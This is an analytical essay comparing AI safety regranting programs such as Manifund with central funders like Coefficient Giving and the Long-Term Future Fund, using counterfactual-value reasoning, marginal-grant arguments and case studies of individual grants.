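# Do regrantors pick better AI safety grants than central funders?

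## How regranting and central grantmaking work

AI safety work aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It includes technical research, policy work and training people for both. Much of it depends on donations, and many donors don't know the field well enough to pick projects themselves. They can give to a central funder, an organization whose staff or committee evaluates proposals and decides on grants. Or they can give a budget to a regrantor, an individual who chooses grants on their own judgement, usually part-time and subject to a light check. Donors disagree about which chooses better grants.

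The question has become more pressing in 2026 because donors may soon have much more money to give. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to roughly $40 billion. That money would be spread across all causes, and nobody knows what share will go to AI safety.

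*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, claims that tens of billions of dollars are waiting on a tiny number of people able to vet projects. The writer Scott Alexander objected in the comments that another funder hires knowledgeable people for a month or two and has them grant millions of dollars using common sense. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works, and that the other funder should stop if it doesn't. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some organizations with funding gaps don't meet its standards or want other donors, and that finding founders for new projects takes far more time than judging applications.

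Manifund, a nonprofit that runs the main regranting program in AI safety, favors part-time grantmakers. In its appeal for 2026, it argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, and that giving out more budgets is easier than hiring and managing more staff. Manifund was raising money for regranting at the time, just as Coefficient Giving was recruiting grantmakers.

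### A grant through a regrantor

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that drew on the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pioneered the model in 2022. The fund announced that it was starting with 21 invited people, whose budgets were typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars and expired after six months. It paid them according to the quality and volume of their grants, and it wanted people who would bring ideas its own staff were likely to miss. The fund shut down when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

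Manifund adopted regranting in 2023, with 14 regrantors and about $2 million. Donors give money to Manifund's registered charity and either choose the regrantors who will allocate it or let Manifund divide it among them. Regrantors can find projects through work or friends, by searching for them, or among the proposals that anyone can post on Manifund's website. Each regrantor decides alone which projects to fund and publishes an explanation. As Manifund described the process at launch, its staff then release the money if they find the grant legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission, even if they don't think the project is a good idea.

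Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, raised money from regrantors in February 2026. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records that Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had asked the group to apply. Nanda gave $200,000 from his regranting budget, and four other regrantors added a total of $165,000. Each of the five could approve or decline a grant without the others' agreement.

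Forethought was the largest project of that funding cycle, and most regrants are much smaller. The cycle ran from spring 2025 to mid-2026, and its 146 grants totaled $2.0 million, an average of about $14,000. Several covered little more than a trip to a conference. For 2025, Manifund offered each regrantor at least $100,000 and looked for people who could spend at least five hours a month meeting recipients and writing up grants. It asks large donors to add 5% for its running costs.

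Speed is one of the program's main selling points. In 2023 Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks after the first conversation between regrantor and recipient. By 2025 it said it could get money into a recipient's bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation when needed.

### A grant through a central funder

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. Anyone could apply. A fund manager investigated each application, often asking for references, and colleagues then scored it. Someone who had served on the fund wrote in a comment on Manifund's launch post that it funded proposals above a certain average score, and conceded that this was overkill for many small grants.

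Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published the fund's figures for January 2022 to April 2023. In that period, the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000 each, and took a median of 29 days to respond to applicants. It accepted 37.4% of all applications, or half of those that passed an initial screening. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month by mid-2023, when the team had four permanent managers and five guests. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022.

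One of those grants gave $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy for mathematical research on AI alignment. Oliver Habryka, the manager who evaluated it, wrote that the work was technically dense and that he had engaged relatively little with its core. He relied on good references and on what he had seen of Kosoy's contributions to online discussions. The process was more formal than Forethought's, but the decision still rested partly on reputation.

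The Long-Term Future Fund's legal host, the charity Centre for Effective Altruism, also influenced its grantmaking. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing lead wrote that grants to individuals, companies and work close to politics created legal and reputational risk for the charity. Over time he had narrowed what he was willing to consider. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head. It gives its response time as six to eight weeks but tells applicants on the application form that replies currently take longer.

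Coefficient Giving works on a larger scale and often does not wait for applications. As well as responding to proposals, it renews grants to organizations it already supports and looks for founders to fill gaps its staff have identified. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, Stanford University's philanthropy center, Tuna explained that the couple chose not to hire grant staff at Good Ventures and instead helped build a separate organization that recommends grants to them and other donors.

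At Coefficient Giving, one investigator makes the case for a grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person, according to its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient Giving promises a decision within three months on proposals to its open calls for field-building, but it can move faster. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million toward an institute planned by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

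These times measure different things. Manifund's week starts after a regrantor has decided to make a grant, so it excludes the time the recipient spent finding a regrantor. The Long-Term Future Fund's 29 days run from application to reply, and the money could take longer. Funders can also decide quickly without regrantors. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants in volume this year, decides on its small "rapid grants" in five days on average, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). A regrantor can still offer money to someone who has not asked for any, which a fund that only reads applications cannot do. Coefficient Giving now makes such offers too, mostly for much larger projects.

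### The ground between

A regrantor's choice is legally a recommendation that a charity can refuse, because the charity holds the money and is responsible for how it is spent. The Future Fund screened its regrantors' proposals for conflicts of interest and potential harm, and warned regrantors that it was less likely to approve grants to organizations that established funders already supported. Manifund does a narrower check but can also stop a payment.

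Central funders also rely on people outside their own staff. The Long-Term Future Fund deliberately chose managers who spent most of their working time on research, policy or running organizations. Its outgoing lead doubted that full-time grantmaking gives people the deep views of the field that good grants require. The case for regranting is similar, and some people do both kinds of grantmaking. Manifund mostly avoided inviting professional grantmakers in 2025 because they already had money to direct. But in *Who we'd like as regrantors*, written for the 2026 program, Manifund welcomes staff of Coefficient Giving and other foundations who come across grants too small or too odd for their employers.

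The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines features of regranting and central grantmaking. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed it since 2019, and Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. In its S-process, several part-time evaluators value each applicant separately. The funders decide how much weight each evaluator gets, and an algorithm turns the valuations into recommended grants. One evaluator can direct some money to an applicant the others see no promise in, which is much harder when a committee averages scores and funds only applicants above a threshold. But evaluators have no budgets of their own, and their influence depends on the weight the funders give them.

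The process is slow, and the main 2026 round took more than five months from the application deadline on April 22 to the recommendations on September 30. Refusals can also come late. Manifund reports that the company administering the round declined to handle some applications that evaluators had recommended, and set up a panel of nine outside organizations to give non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. In October the fund withdrew one recommendation it had already announced, because of the recipient's public statements.

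That recipient had already received a speculation grant, a fast grant that one person makes outside the round. About 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to make these grants, and the fund later scores their choices against the S-process. So one of the larger central funders runs a regranting program with several times the budget of Manifund's.

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, mixes the two in a similar way. Fifteen evaluators rank projects for a group of donors. Some invited "direct grantors" can also fund a project immediately, and the next round reimburses them from the first money it allocates to that project. Its organizers expect about $45 million to flow through the first round, but they had published no list of recipients by November 1.

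Manifund has also begun to recruit self-funded regrantors, who give away at least $50,000 of their own money. They choose the grants, and Manifund handles the contracts, payments and fiscal sponsorship, which lets recipients that aren't registered charities receive grants through one. The offer is aimed largely at AI company employees, many of whom were good regrantors in earlier years but had little money of their own. Self-funded regrantors don't have to trust someone else's judgement, but it is still unclear whether their own is better than a fund's.

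### How large the programs are

The table gives the latest totals, mostly from Manifund's figures of November 1, 2026. Coefficient Giving's totals come from its own figures and cover technical safety, security and field-building. The last column shows the average grant size in dollars.

| Program | Who decides | 2025 | 2026 | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regranting | Individual regrantors | $2.0m (cycle to mid-2026) | Seeking $2m to $5m | About $14,000 |
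| Speculation grants | About 40 individuals | No separate total | Budgets of about $20m | No separate figure |
| S-process, main round | 12 evaluators and two funders in 2026 | $34.3m | $63.1m | About $550,000 (2026) |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Committee of managers | $1.2m | Closed in August; successor began with about $1m | About $58,000 (2025) |
| Coefficient Giving | Investigator and one approver | $351m | On track for over $1bn | About $1.7m (main AI fund, 2025) |

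At this year's pace, Coefficient Giving commits more in a day than Manifund's regrantors gave in their whole 2025 cycle. Those regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million since 2023. Donations of all kinds through Manifund totaled $7.05 million between January and the start of November 2026.

Regrantors and central funders are hard to compare fairly because their grants differ in size. A regrantor with $100,000 cannot fund a laboratory, and a foundation with a billion dollars to give away will rarely spend staff time on a $5,000 travel grant. They compete most directly over first grants to individuals and new groups. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make these grants, and BlueDot Impact, Manifund and the fund's successor now do.

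### Hits-based giving

Funders of such early work generally expect most of their grants to achieve little. They accept this because they expect a few very successful grants to produce most of the benefit, an approach called hits-based giving. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, tells donors that most of its grants will return little or nothing and that occasional large successes make up for them.

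Suppose a grantmaker spends $2 million on 100 grants of $20,000. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but one does as much good as a donor would gladly have paid $10 million for, so the portfolio returns five times its cost. A more cautious grantmaker whose 100 grants each do good worth twice their cost gets a lower return, but the first grantmaker's return depends entirely on one grant. Without it, the $2 million would have achieved nothing.

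Supporters of regranting and of central grantmaking both accept this reasoning. Manifund also argues that a person who decides alone and is accountable for the result will back more unusual projects than a committee would. Coefficient Giving is a central funder, but its chief executive, Alexander Berger, describes its early move into AI safety as a bet on a low probability of a very large outcome.

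## What "better grants" can mean

When people say regrantors pick better grants, they may mean that the average regrant does more good per dollar than a central funder's average grant. They may also mean that regrantors would do more good with the next dollar, or that regranting does more good per hour of grantmakers' time. Others care most about finding the rare projects that succeed on a huge scale, or about avoiding harmful projects. A program can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

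By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund had made grants through regrantors, an open call for applications and its own staff's searches. The FTX Future Fund (2022) judged the regrants to be about as good on average as its other grants. But its staff would not have known about most of the regranted projects, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. Grants that staff found themselves were also worth the time they took, but the best of those projects would largely have been funded elsewhere. It was too early to tell whether the regrantors' new projects would do well.

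The fund judged its own programs after about four months, and it counted only its own team's time. Regranting moves much of the work from staff to part-time regrantors, so it looks efficient on any measure that leaves out the regrantors' hours.

Finding rare successes can also conflict with avoiding harm. The Long-Term Future Fund wrote in 2023 that it would never fund a project it expected to do net harm, however much money it had. Few funders would disagree, but they differ in how sure they need to be that a project won't do net harm. A funder that refuses whenever the risks are unclear will reject some very good projects, and the FTX Future Fund suspected that its own screening had rejected some.

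### Good decisions and good outcomes

Luck can make a good grant decision look bad or a careless one look good. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* rates a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as highly as one that is certain to prevent 500. Yet the risky grant will achieve nothing nine times out of ten, and someone who makes ten such grants still has about a 35% chance of having no successes.

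To judge a grant decision, a reviewer needs to know what the grantmaker knew and expected at the time. Coefficient Giving asks its investigators to forecast a grant's odds of success and tracks those forecasts. Manifund's regrantors publish their reasons instead. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson considered both the outcome and the reasoning behind two regrantors' grants to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. The outcome was growth from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers after the first grant. As evidence that the decision was sound, he cited a comment by one of the regrantors, Joel Becker, who had argued that philanthropists avoided the subject because they lacked expertise and feared the politics.

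A better grant can also come from better information rather than better judgment. Suppose a committee rejects a strong researcher because the application is vague, and a regrantor who has worked with the researcher funds them. The regrantor made the better grant, but both may have judged well on what they knew, and the committee might have funded the researcher too after one phone call.

### Counterfactual value

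A project can succeed and still owe little to a particular grant, because another funder would have paid for it. This formula gives the difference the grant made:

Counterfactual value = (N × V) + (L × E) − A

- N is the chance that nobody else would ever have paid for the project.
- V is the good the whole project does.
- L is the chance that somebody else would have paid for it later.
- E is the extra good that comes from starting earlier.
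- A is the good the same money would have done elsewhere.

V, E and A need a common unit, such as lives saved or a grantmaker's own points. N and L can add up to less than 100%, because another funder might have paid for the project at the same time, in which case the grant doesn't change the project. V is negative if the project is harmful, and funding a harmful project is worse when nobody else would have funded it, because the harm would not otherwise have happened.

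Suppose a regrantor has $50,000 and can fund one of two projects. The excellent one is two and a half times as valuable as the modest one, but a large funder would almost certainly pay for it three months later. Hardly anyone else would fund the modest one. Starting either project three months earlier adds a tenth of its value.

| | Modest project | Excellent project |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the project (V) | 40 | 100 |
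| Chance nobody else would pay (N) | 80% | 5% |
| Chance someone would pay three months later (L) | 20% | 95% |
| Value of starting earlier (E) | 4 | 10 |
| Value of the money elsewhere (A) | 10 | 10 |
| Counterfactual value | 22.8 | 4.5 |

The modest project comes out as five times as good a use of the money. A regrantor who follows the formula will pass over some projects that later become famous, so their grants will look less impressive to anyone who compares track records. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker wrote that he aimed for a good funding ecosystem, even if his own grants appeared to have a lower return as a result. He left several projects he liked to funders who could evaluate them more easily, and those funders funded all of them.

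The formula undervalues the excellent project because, if the regrantor pays for it, the large funder keeps $50,000 to spend on something else. If that other use is also worth 10 points, the excellent project's score rises to 14 and the modest one's to 24.8. The gap narrows, but the modest project still ranks higher. The excellent project would rank higher only if the large funder could do more than twice as much good with the $50,000 as the regrantor could do elsewhere. This correction matters in a field with a few careful large funders, because their next-best grant may be nearly as good as the one they no longer need to make. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual use of its funding* makes this argument about charities that get most of their money from one thoughtful donor.

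GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) gives an example from global health. GiveWell supports a program that gives children preventive malaria medicine, and it estimated the chance that another large malaria funder would otherwise fund it at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. This is one important reason GiveWell rated the program about 30 times as cost-effective as handing out cash in Sokoto, but only about 11 times in Togo.

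GiveWell has said that such percentages are necessarily subjective guesses, though it has occasionally checked how often other funders supported programs it had declined. AI safety grantmakers also have to guess, and regrantors who want to look good have a reason to guess that nobody else would have funded their grantees.

Some grants attract money from other funders rather than replacing it. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes a hypothetical charity that spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750. Similarly, if a regrantor's small first grant helps a new group win $1 million from a central funder, the regrantor can take some credit for what the $1 million achieves, minus what the central funder would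 otherwise have achieved with it.

The formula can also mislead funders when they all use it. If a regrantor and a foundation each wait because they think the other will probably pay, a good project gets funded late or not at all, a problem Manifund (2026) calls "funder chicken."

### Speed and judgement

The value of a fast grant comes from E in the formula, the benefit of starting earlier, and doesn't show that the grantmaker chose better. Becker avoided grants he considered obvious, such as paying International Mathematical Olympiad medalists to change careers, because he expected others to fund them if they were any good. A regrantor who paid such a medalist within a week might do some good by being quick, but a slower funder would have picked the same person.

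One of the FTX Future Fund's regrants shows both advantages. A regrantor had the judgement and initiative to notice a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund's procedure let it approve the grant within 24 hours, so the student could accept while an offer from a law firm was pending.

Manifund argues that helping a safety project start three months earlier can be very valuable in itself. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. The argument would hold for a project whose results arrive just in time to influence that company. It is less convincing for a project that will spend the three months hiring, or whose results nobody will use for years. In the example above, a three-month head start would have to be worth about 31%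 of a project's total value before the excellent project overtook the modest one.

Timaeus, a research group, got its first research funding from Manifund's regrantors. Richardson thought its later funding would probably have come anyway, and estimated the gain from the early grants at several months. But going first can involve more than speed. When every funder is waiting for someone else to commit, the first has to decide without the reassurance of others' approval.

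### Average grants and marginal grants

An extra donation lets a fund make grants it would otherwise have turned down, and these tend to be weaker than its average grant. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund tried to make this clear to donors, who sometimes assume that they are paying for a fund's average or even best work. It published made-up grants, based on real applications, that it might make at different budgets. With $100,000 for six months, it would have paid for such things as a year of independent research by a highly recommended graduate in theoretical computer science. With $5 million, it might also have spent $15,000 on translating a series of blog posts into Spanish. With $10 million, it might have sent a student to a conference to present research that its managers did not find particularly impactful.

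The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for grants as donations fell behind applications. Managers scored applications from −5 to +5, and the average score needed for a grant rose from 2.0 before November 2022 to 2.5 and then to 2.9. The fund later told donors in *The grant decision boundary* that more money would pay for projects similar in quality to, or slightly worse than, those it had narrowly accepted or rejected. So the average quality of its past grants was of little use to a donor choosing between the fund and a regrantor. The quality of these borderline projects was a better guide.

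A higher success rate doesn't show who makes the better marginal grants either. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains why with an example about police searches. Officers search every driver they think is at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. In one group, each driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying it, and in the other, either a 1% or a 50% chance. The officers find contraband in 75% of searches in the first group and 50% in the second, although they use the same 10% threshold for both.

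A regrantor who works among strong researchers may see three-quarters of their grants succeed, while a fund that takes applications from anyone sees half succeed, even if both would accept any project with a 10% chance of success. The regrantor's higher success rate then comes from having better candidates, which is a real advantage but doesn't show better judgement. Simoiu and colleagues construct a case in which the group with the higher success rate (44% against 39%) is held to a lower bar (25% against 30%). A regrantor could likewise have the better record and still make worse marginal grants, meaning those that only just clear the bar.

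### The first $100,000

Manifund claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. This is a claim about marginal grants. It assumes that people fund the best projects they know of first, so each further grant tends to be worse. It also relies on Manifund's argument that every grantmaker's network, location and expertise limit what they notice, so many newcomers will know of a few good projects that professionals have missed.

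Suppose a professional gives away $10 million. The best grants do $10 of good per dollar, the worst do $2, and the average is $6. A newcomer's first $100,000 does $4 of good per dollar. Moving $100,000 from the bottom of the professional's list to the newcomer adds $200,000 of good, even though the professional is better on average. But if the newcomer's returns fall to $2 after $300,000, any further money should stay with the professional. This supports giving many people small budgets, but it doesn't support replacing professionals.

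Becker's experience as a regrantor supports the limit on budgets. He expected returns to fall faster for one regrantor than for a central operation, because a regrantor hears about fewer projects. He wrote in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that this also makes a regrantor's early grants "look unusually strong." A donor who doubles a regrantor's budget after a good first year may find the later grants weaker.

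The comparison depends just as much on how bad a professional's last grants are. The Long-Term Future Fund's examples suggest a steep decline in quality, but the fund also wrote that with a lot more money it might look for projects itself instead of lowering its bar. Coefficient Giving requires each grant to reach a minimum expected return. If it keeps to that minimum and leaves money unspent, its last grant is still decent, and a newcomer has to beat the minimum.

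Professional grantmakers may also run out of time before they run out of good projects, as Coefficient Giving's recruitment post implied. In that case, their last $100,000 in grants may do nearly as much good as their first. Regrantors would still be useful, because they would grant money that would otherwise go unspent, but that would not show that they pick better grants.

Newcomers also have to recognize which of the projects they know are good. Their first $100,000 may go to the best projects they know of, but they have the least experience when they spend it. In its 2025 announcement, Manifund acknowledged that grantmaking may improve with practice and that budgets may go further with experienced grantmakers.

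Manifund's larger plan for 2026 relies on more than this argument. With $5 million, Manifund would start 15 proven regrantors on $200,000 each and 20 others on $50,000 each, so three-quarters of the $4 million in starting budgets would go to people who have made regrants before. Their next grants won't necessarily be worse than their earlier ones, because new projects appear every year. But the case for giving them more money depends mainly on how their earlier grants turned out.

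## Local knowledge: do regrantors find people whom others miss?

Manifund's case for giving many people small budgets depends on their knowing of good projects that professional grantmakers have missed. Richardson's example in *What makes a good "regrant"?* is Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had mentored the founder of Timaeus before helping to fund him. Richardson argues that donors can see from public information that Hubinger does good work, but they need regranting to benefit from what he privately knows about other people.

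This argument from local knowledge has five premises:

1. Useful facts about people and projects are scattered among those who work near them.
2. Many of these facts get lost when someone writes them into an application or a reference.
3. Regrantors know such facts.
4. Regrantors act on them, by looking for people and offering them money.
5. Central funders would not have found and funded the same people.

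A central funder would not need regrantors if it could learn what they know by making a few phone calls. If it would have funded the same people anyway, regrantors would at most save some time.

### Knowledge that is hard to pass on

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek's essay against central economic planning, is the classic argument that useful knowledge is scattered among many people. Hayek pointed out that much of what matters in business is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place." A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about opportunities that last a few days. Such facts never reach a planner's statistics, so Hayek wanted the people on the spot to make decisions.

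But Hayek thought people with local knowledge also need to know how their decisions fit in with everyone else's, and that in a market they learn this from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. Grantmaking has no such price, so a regrantor may know that a researcher is talented without knowing how likely another funder is to pay or how much good the money would do elsewhere. A central funder that talks to other funders every week will often know more about both.

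In *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2002), the financial economist Jeremy Stein calls information "soft" if only the person who gathered it can verify it. For example, a bank's loan officer may trust the owner of a small company after years of dealing with her, but be unable to prove to head office that she is honest. Stein compares small firms, in which one manager controls the money, with a hierarchy whose managers compete for money from the top. In the hierarchy, a manager with soft information cannot make a convincing case and may lose the money to another division, so they have little reason to gather such information. A manager with a guaranteed budget has more reason to gather it because they can act on whatever they learn.

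In Stein's model, the hierarchy does better when managers can turn their information into something others can check, because they then do research to win more money and the head of the firm can compare every project. In AI safety, anyone can read a researcher's papers, code and forum posts. A colleague also knows whether the researcher finishes what they start or takes criticism well, which a stranger would struggle to verify. If Stein is right, regrantors should have their biggest advantage with people who have worked closely with them but published little.

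### What three regrantors knew

Joel Becker's grant to Robert Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, depended heavily on private knowledge. Becker had shared a house with Long for a couple of months in early 2023. That year he heard Long describe experiments that would need access to the leading companies' models, then decide not to ask for it. Becker found this preposterous, because he considered Long one of the world's top experts on the subject and knew Long had good contacts at those companies. He also knew that Long spent a little less than half his time on interviews, job applications and requests for funding.

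In October 2023 Becker paid $7,200 for 120 hours of Long's time over five weeks, so that Long could do research and plan a strategy instead. Smaller donations brought the total to about $12,000. Long's application, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, had mentioned the interviews and the job search, but not the request he had persuaded himself not to make.

Long himself was easy to find. He had a doctorate from New York University and had led a research group on digital minds at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He had just completed a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. Becker admitted that Long did not need the money "in some sense," and institutions had paid for his earlier work.

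Still, few funders were looking for projects on AI consciousness in 2023. In *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, zdgroff (2025) announced a program for such work at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and said the area had been "seriously overlooked" for years. Another funder might well have supported Long's career, but probably no one else would have paid for those five weeks.

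Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch" and said it had helped him finish a paper on whether language models' reports about themselves could be evidence of moral status. The paper was already under way when Becker made the grant. The Center for AI Safety's online profile *Robert Long* also describes him as working on a paper about introspection and self-report. About a year after the grant, Long founded Eleos AI, a research group on AI welfare. Some of the research probably happened sooner because of Becker's money, but there is much less reason to think that Eleos AI's existence depended on it.

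Becker started with less private knowledge of ChinaTalk. He knew its founder, Jordan Schneider, from years of listening to the podcast. Schneider's application on Manifund's website, *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, asked for $150,000 for its main project. Becker found it unfocused. He also could not understand why the best English-language coverage of China he had found was running on $35,000 a year. He worried that better-informed people had looked at Schneider's expertise and found it lacking.

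When Becker asked how ChinaTalk expected to have an impact, Schneider said he was uncomfortable answering many of the questions in public. They spoke privately, and Becker learned which senior US officials Schneider had briefed. Becker then consulted a China expert who had once doubted Schneider's technical knowledge, and a senior researcher whose judgement of grants he trusted. Both were excited about the grant, and Becker offered $10,000. He and Hubinger eventually gave about $37,000.

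The application had left out very important information, as the argument from local knowledge predicts. But Becker got it with one call and two references, and a central funder could have done the same. On the call he also learned that Open Philanthropy already knew about ChinaTalk. Luke Muehlhauser, who made AI governance grants there, was reportedly very enthusiastic about it but too busy to consider such a small grant.

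Manifund has described the regrants as ChinaTalk's first outside funding, but that appears to be wrong. Marginal Revolution's *The third cohort of Emergent Ventures recipients* (2019) lists Schneider as the winner of a grant for a "newsletter and podcast" about Chinese technology, four years before Becker's offer. The size of that grant is not public, and ChinaTalk had no outside funding at the time it applied to Manifund. Emergent Ventures is a small-grants program run by the economist Tyler Cowen, who relies largely on his own judgement. So an individual did back Schneider early, but Cowen was not an AI safety regrantor. Two other funders, Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving, have since supported ChinaTalk, and nobody knows whether they would have done so without the regrants.

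Braden Leach, the law student who chose one of the FTX Future Fund's regrants over a law firm, is a better example of discovery. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) report in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the $175,000 grant paid for research at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Their account doesn't suggest that the regrantor already knew Leach. The regrantor read a paper that anyone could have read, knew enough to see that it was good, and took the trouble to make an offer.

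A fund that waits for applications would have missed Leach unless he had thought to apply before taking the law firm job. A biosecurity specialist at a foundation could have read the same paper and made the same offer, but there is no sign that one did. The Future Fund credited the regrantor with making the difference, but it was judging its own program, and Leach's career was only beginning.

The grant that relied most on private knowledge therefore went to an established expert, while the clearest discovery came from a public document. The Future Fund's other regrants also suggest that regrantors helped more by finding projects than by knowing things they could not pass on. The fund's staff had not known of most of these projects, but they thought that, once told about them, they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion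 much extra weight.

By mid-June 2022, about ten weeks after the program had expanded to more than 100 regrantors, over half of them had not made a grant. Others had spent their whole budgets and received more. Stein's model explains why a guaranteed budget gives people a reason to look for projects, but that reason was evidently not enough for many busy people with other jobs.

### Where Manifund's money went in 2025

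Examples like these are easy to pick after the fact, so it helps to look at a whole year of grants. In 2025, Manifund defined a "local" grant for its regrantors as one within their own network that Open Philanthropy and other funders did not already know about. It added that large funders should already know about any organization that had raised more than $1 million. By that standard, Hubinger's grants to his own trainees were more local than his grant to MATS, the program through which he mentored them.

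More than a third of the money in the 2025 cycle went to four organizations that were already well known in AI safety.

| Recipient | What it does | Number of regrants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Research on the transition to superintelligent AI | 5 | $365,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the LessWrong forum and the Lighthaven venue | 4 | $135,000 |
| Apart Research | Research sprints and fellowships for newcomers | 5 | $115,000 |
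| AI Digest | Interactive explainers and demonstrations of AI | 7 | $97,000 |
| Everyone else | | 125 | About $1.3 million |

Together the four received about $712,000 of the $2.0 million. A donor without special access could have found any of them by asking a few people in the field or by reading LessWrong.

The regrantors have a good reply for some of this money. Lauren Mangla, who gave Lightcone $50,000, wrote that Lightcone has a harder time than others getting money from "the usual suspects," and Thomas Larsen gave a similar reason for his $10,000. Gavin Leech, who gave to Apart, noted that several groups doing comparable work also struggle to get institutional funding. A regrant can have high counterfactual value if the usual funders refuse an organization for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Manifund makes the same point about projects that Open Philanthropy likes but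 cannot fund because of the risk to its own reputation.

This reply applies to Lightcone and Apart, which together received $250,000, but it is less convincing for Forethought and AI Digest. In their comments on those two, the regrantors mostly praised their work, although Alexandra Bates also thought Forethought was at least somewhat short of money.

Even where the reply succeeds, it depends on regrantors' freedom from other funders' constraints rather than on local knowledge. Funders that turn Lightcone down generally know a great deal about it, and a donor with the same freedom as regrantors could give to it directly. Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, drew a similar distinction in a note to Richardson's review. He wanted regrants to resemble the first investments in people whom others undervalue. Grants to organizations with plenty of money reminded him of late top-ups to a startup that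 everyone already knows is good.

The other grants in the cycle look more like what Manifund intended. Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an early-stage safety group in Sydney. His colleagues had strongly influenced his view of the group, and no one else funded it through Manifund. Leech gave $97,000 to a feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI. He vouched for the filmmaker's claim that his AI-assisted method cost less than a tenth as much as traditional production, a claim most foundation staff would have struggled to check. Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who want to blog about AI, because he thought existing funders had overlooked it.

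About half of the 146 grants were for roughly $5,000 or less, but together they made up less than a tenth of the money. Most of the grants went to small projects that a large foundation would never consider, while a large share of the money went to organizations that other funders knew.

### Whose networks?

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, and Chen made 68 of the cycle's 146 grants, though their budgets supplied only about 15% of the money. Both hear about an unusual number of projects, Kidd through hundreds of MATS trainees and Chen through Manifund's website. The program depended heavily on these two, who are among the best-connected people in the field, to find recipients for small grants.

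The other regrantors mostly came from the same professional community. The first ten that Manifund announced for 2025 included people from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, METR, Constellation and the AI Futures Project. Most of the ten worked for organizations based in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where central funders also have many of their contacts. At least four had received regrants themselves in earlier years. Choosing past grantees as regrantors rewards people who have done well, but it also means that the program recruits people it has already found.

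Overlap between regrantors' networks reduces the number of new people that each extra regrantor brings in. Suppose ten regrantors each know 30 promising people who need money. If their networks don't overlap, they can find 300 people. If all ten know the same 24 people and each knows six whom the other regrantors don't, they can find only 84. A central funder with the same shared contacts will also know the 24, so the regrantors can add 60.

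For 2026, Manifund has published a list of 34 people it would like as regrantors, not all of whom have agreed. Six of them work at Anthropic. At least four others have evaluated grants for the Long-Term Future Fund or Coefficient Giving. One category is for people with interesting networks who might connect the program to other fields and countries. It contains one person, a college student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, and Manifund acknowledges that it needs more.

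The new funding programs also draw on the same people. *Find funding fast* reports that one program recruited Kidd, Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, all Manifund regrantors, as its first reviewers. An applicant these three don't think highly of may therefore be rejected by two programs that look independent.

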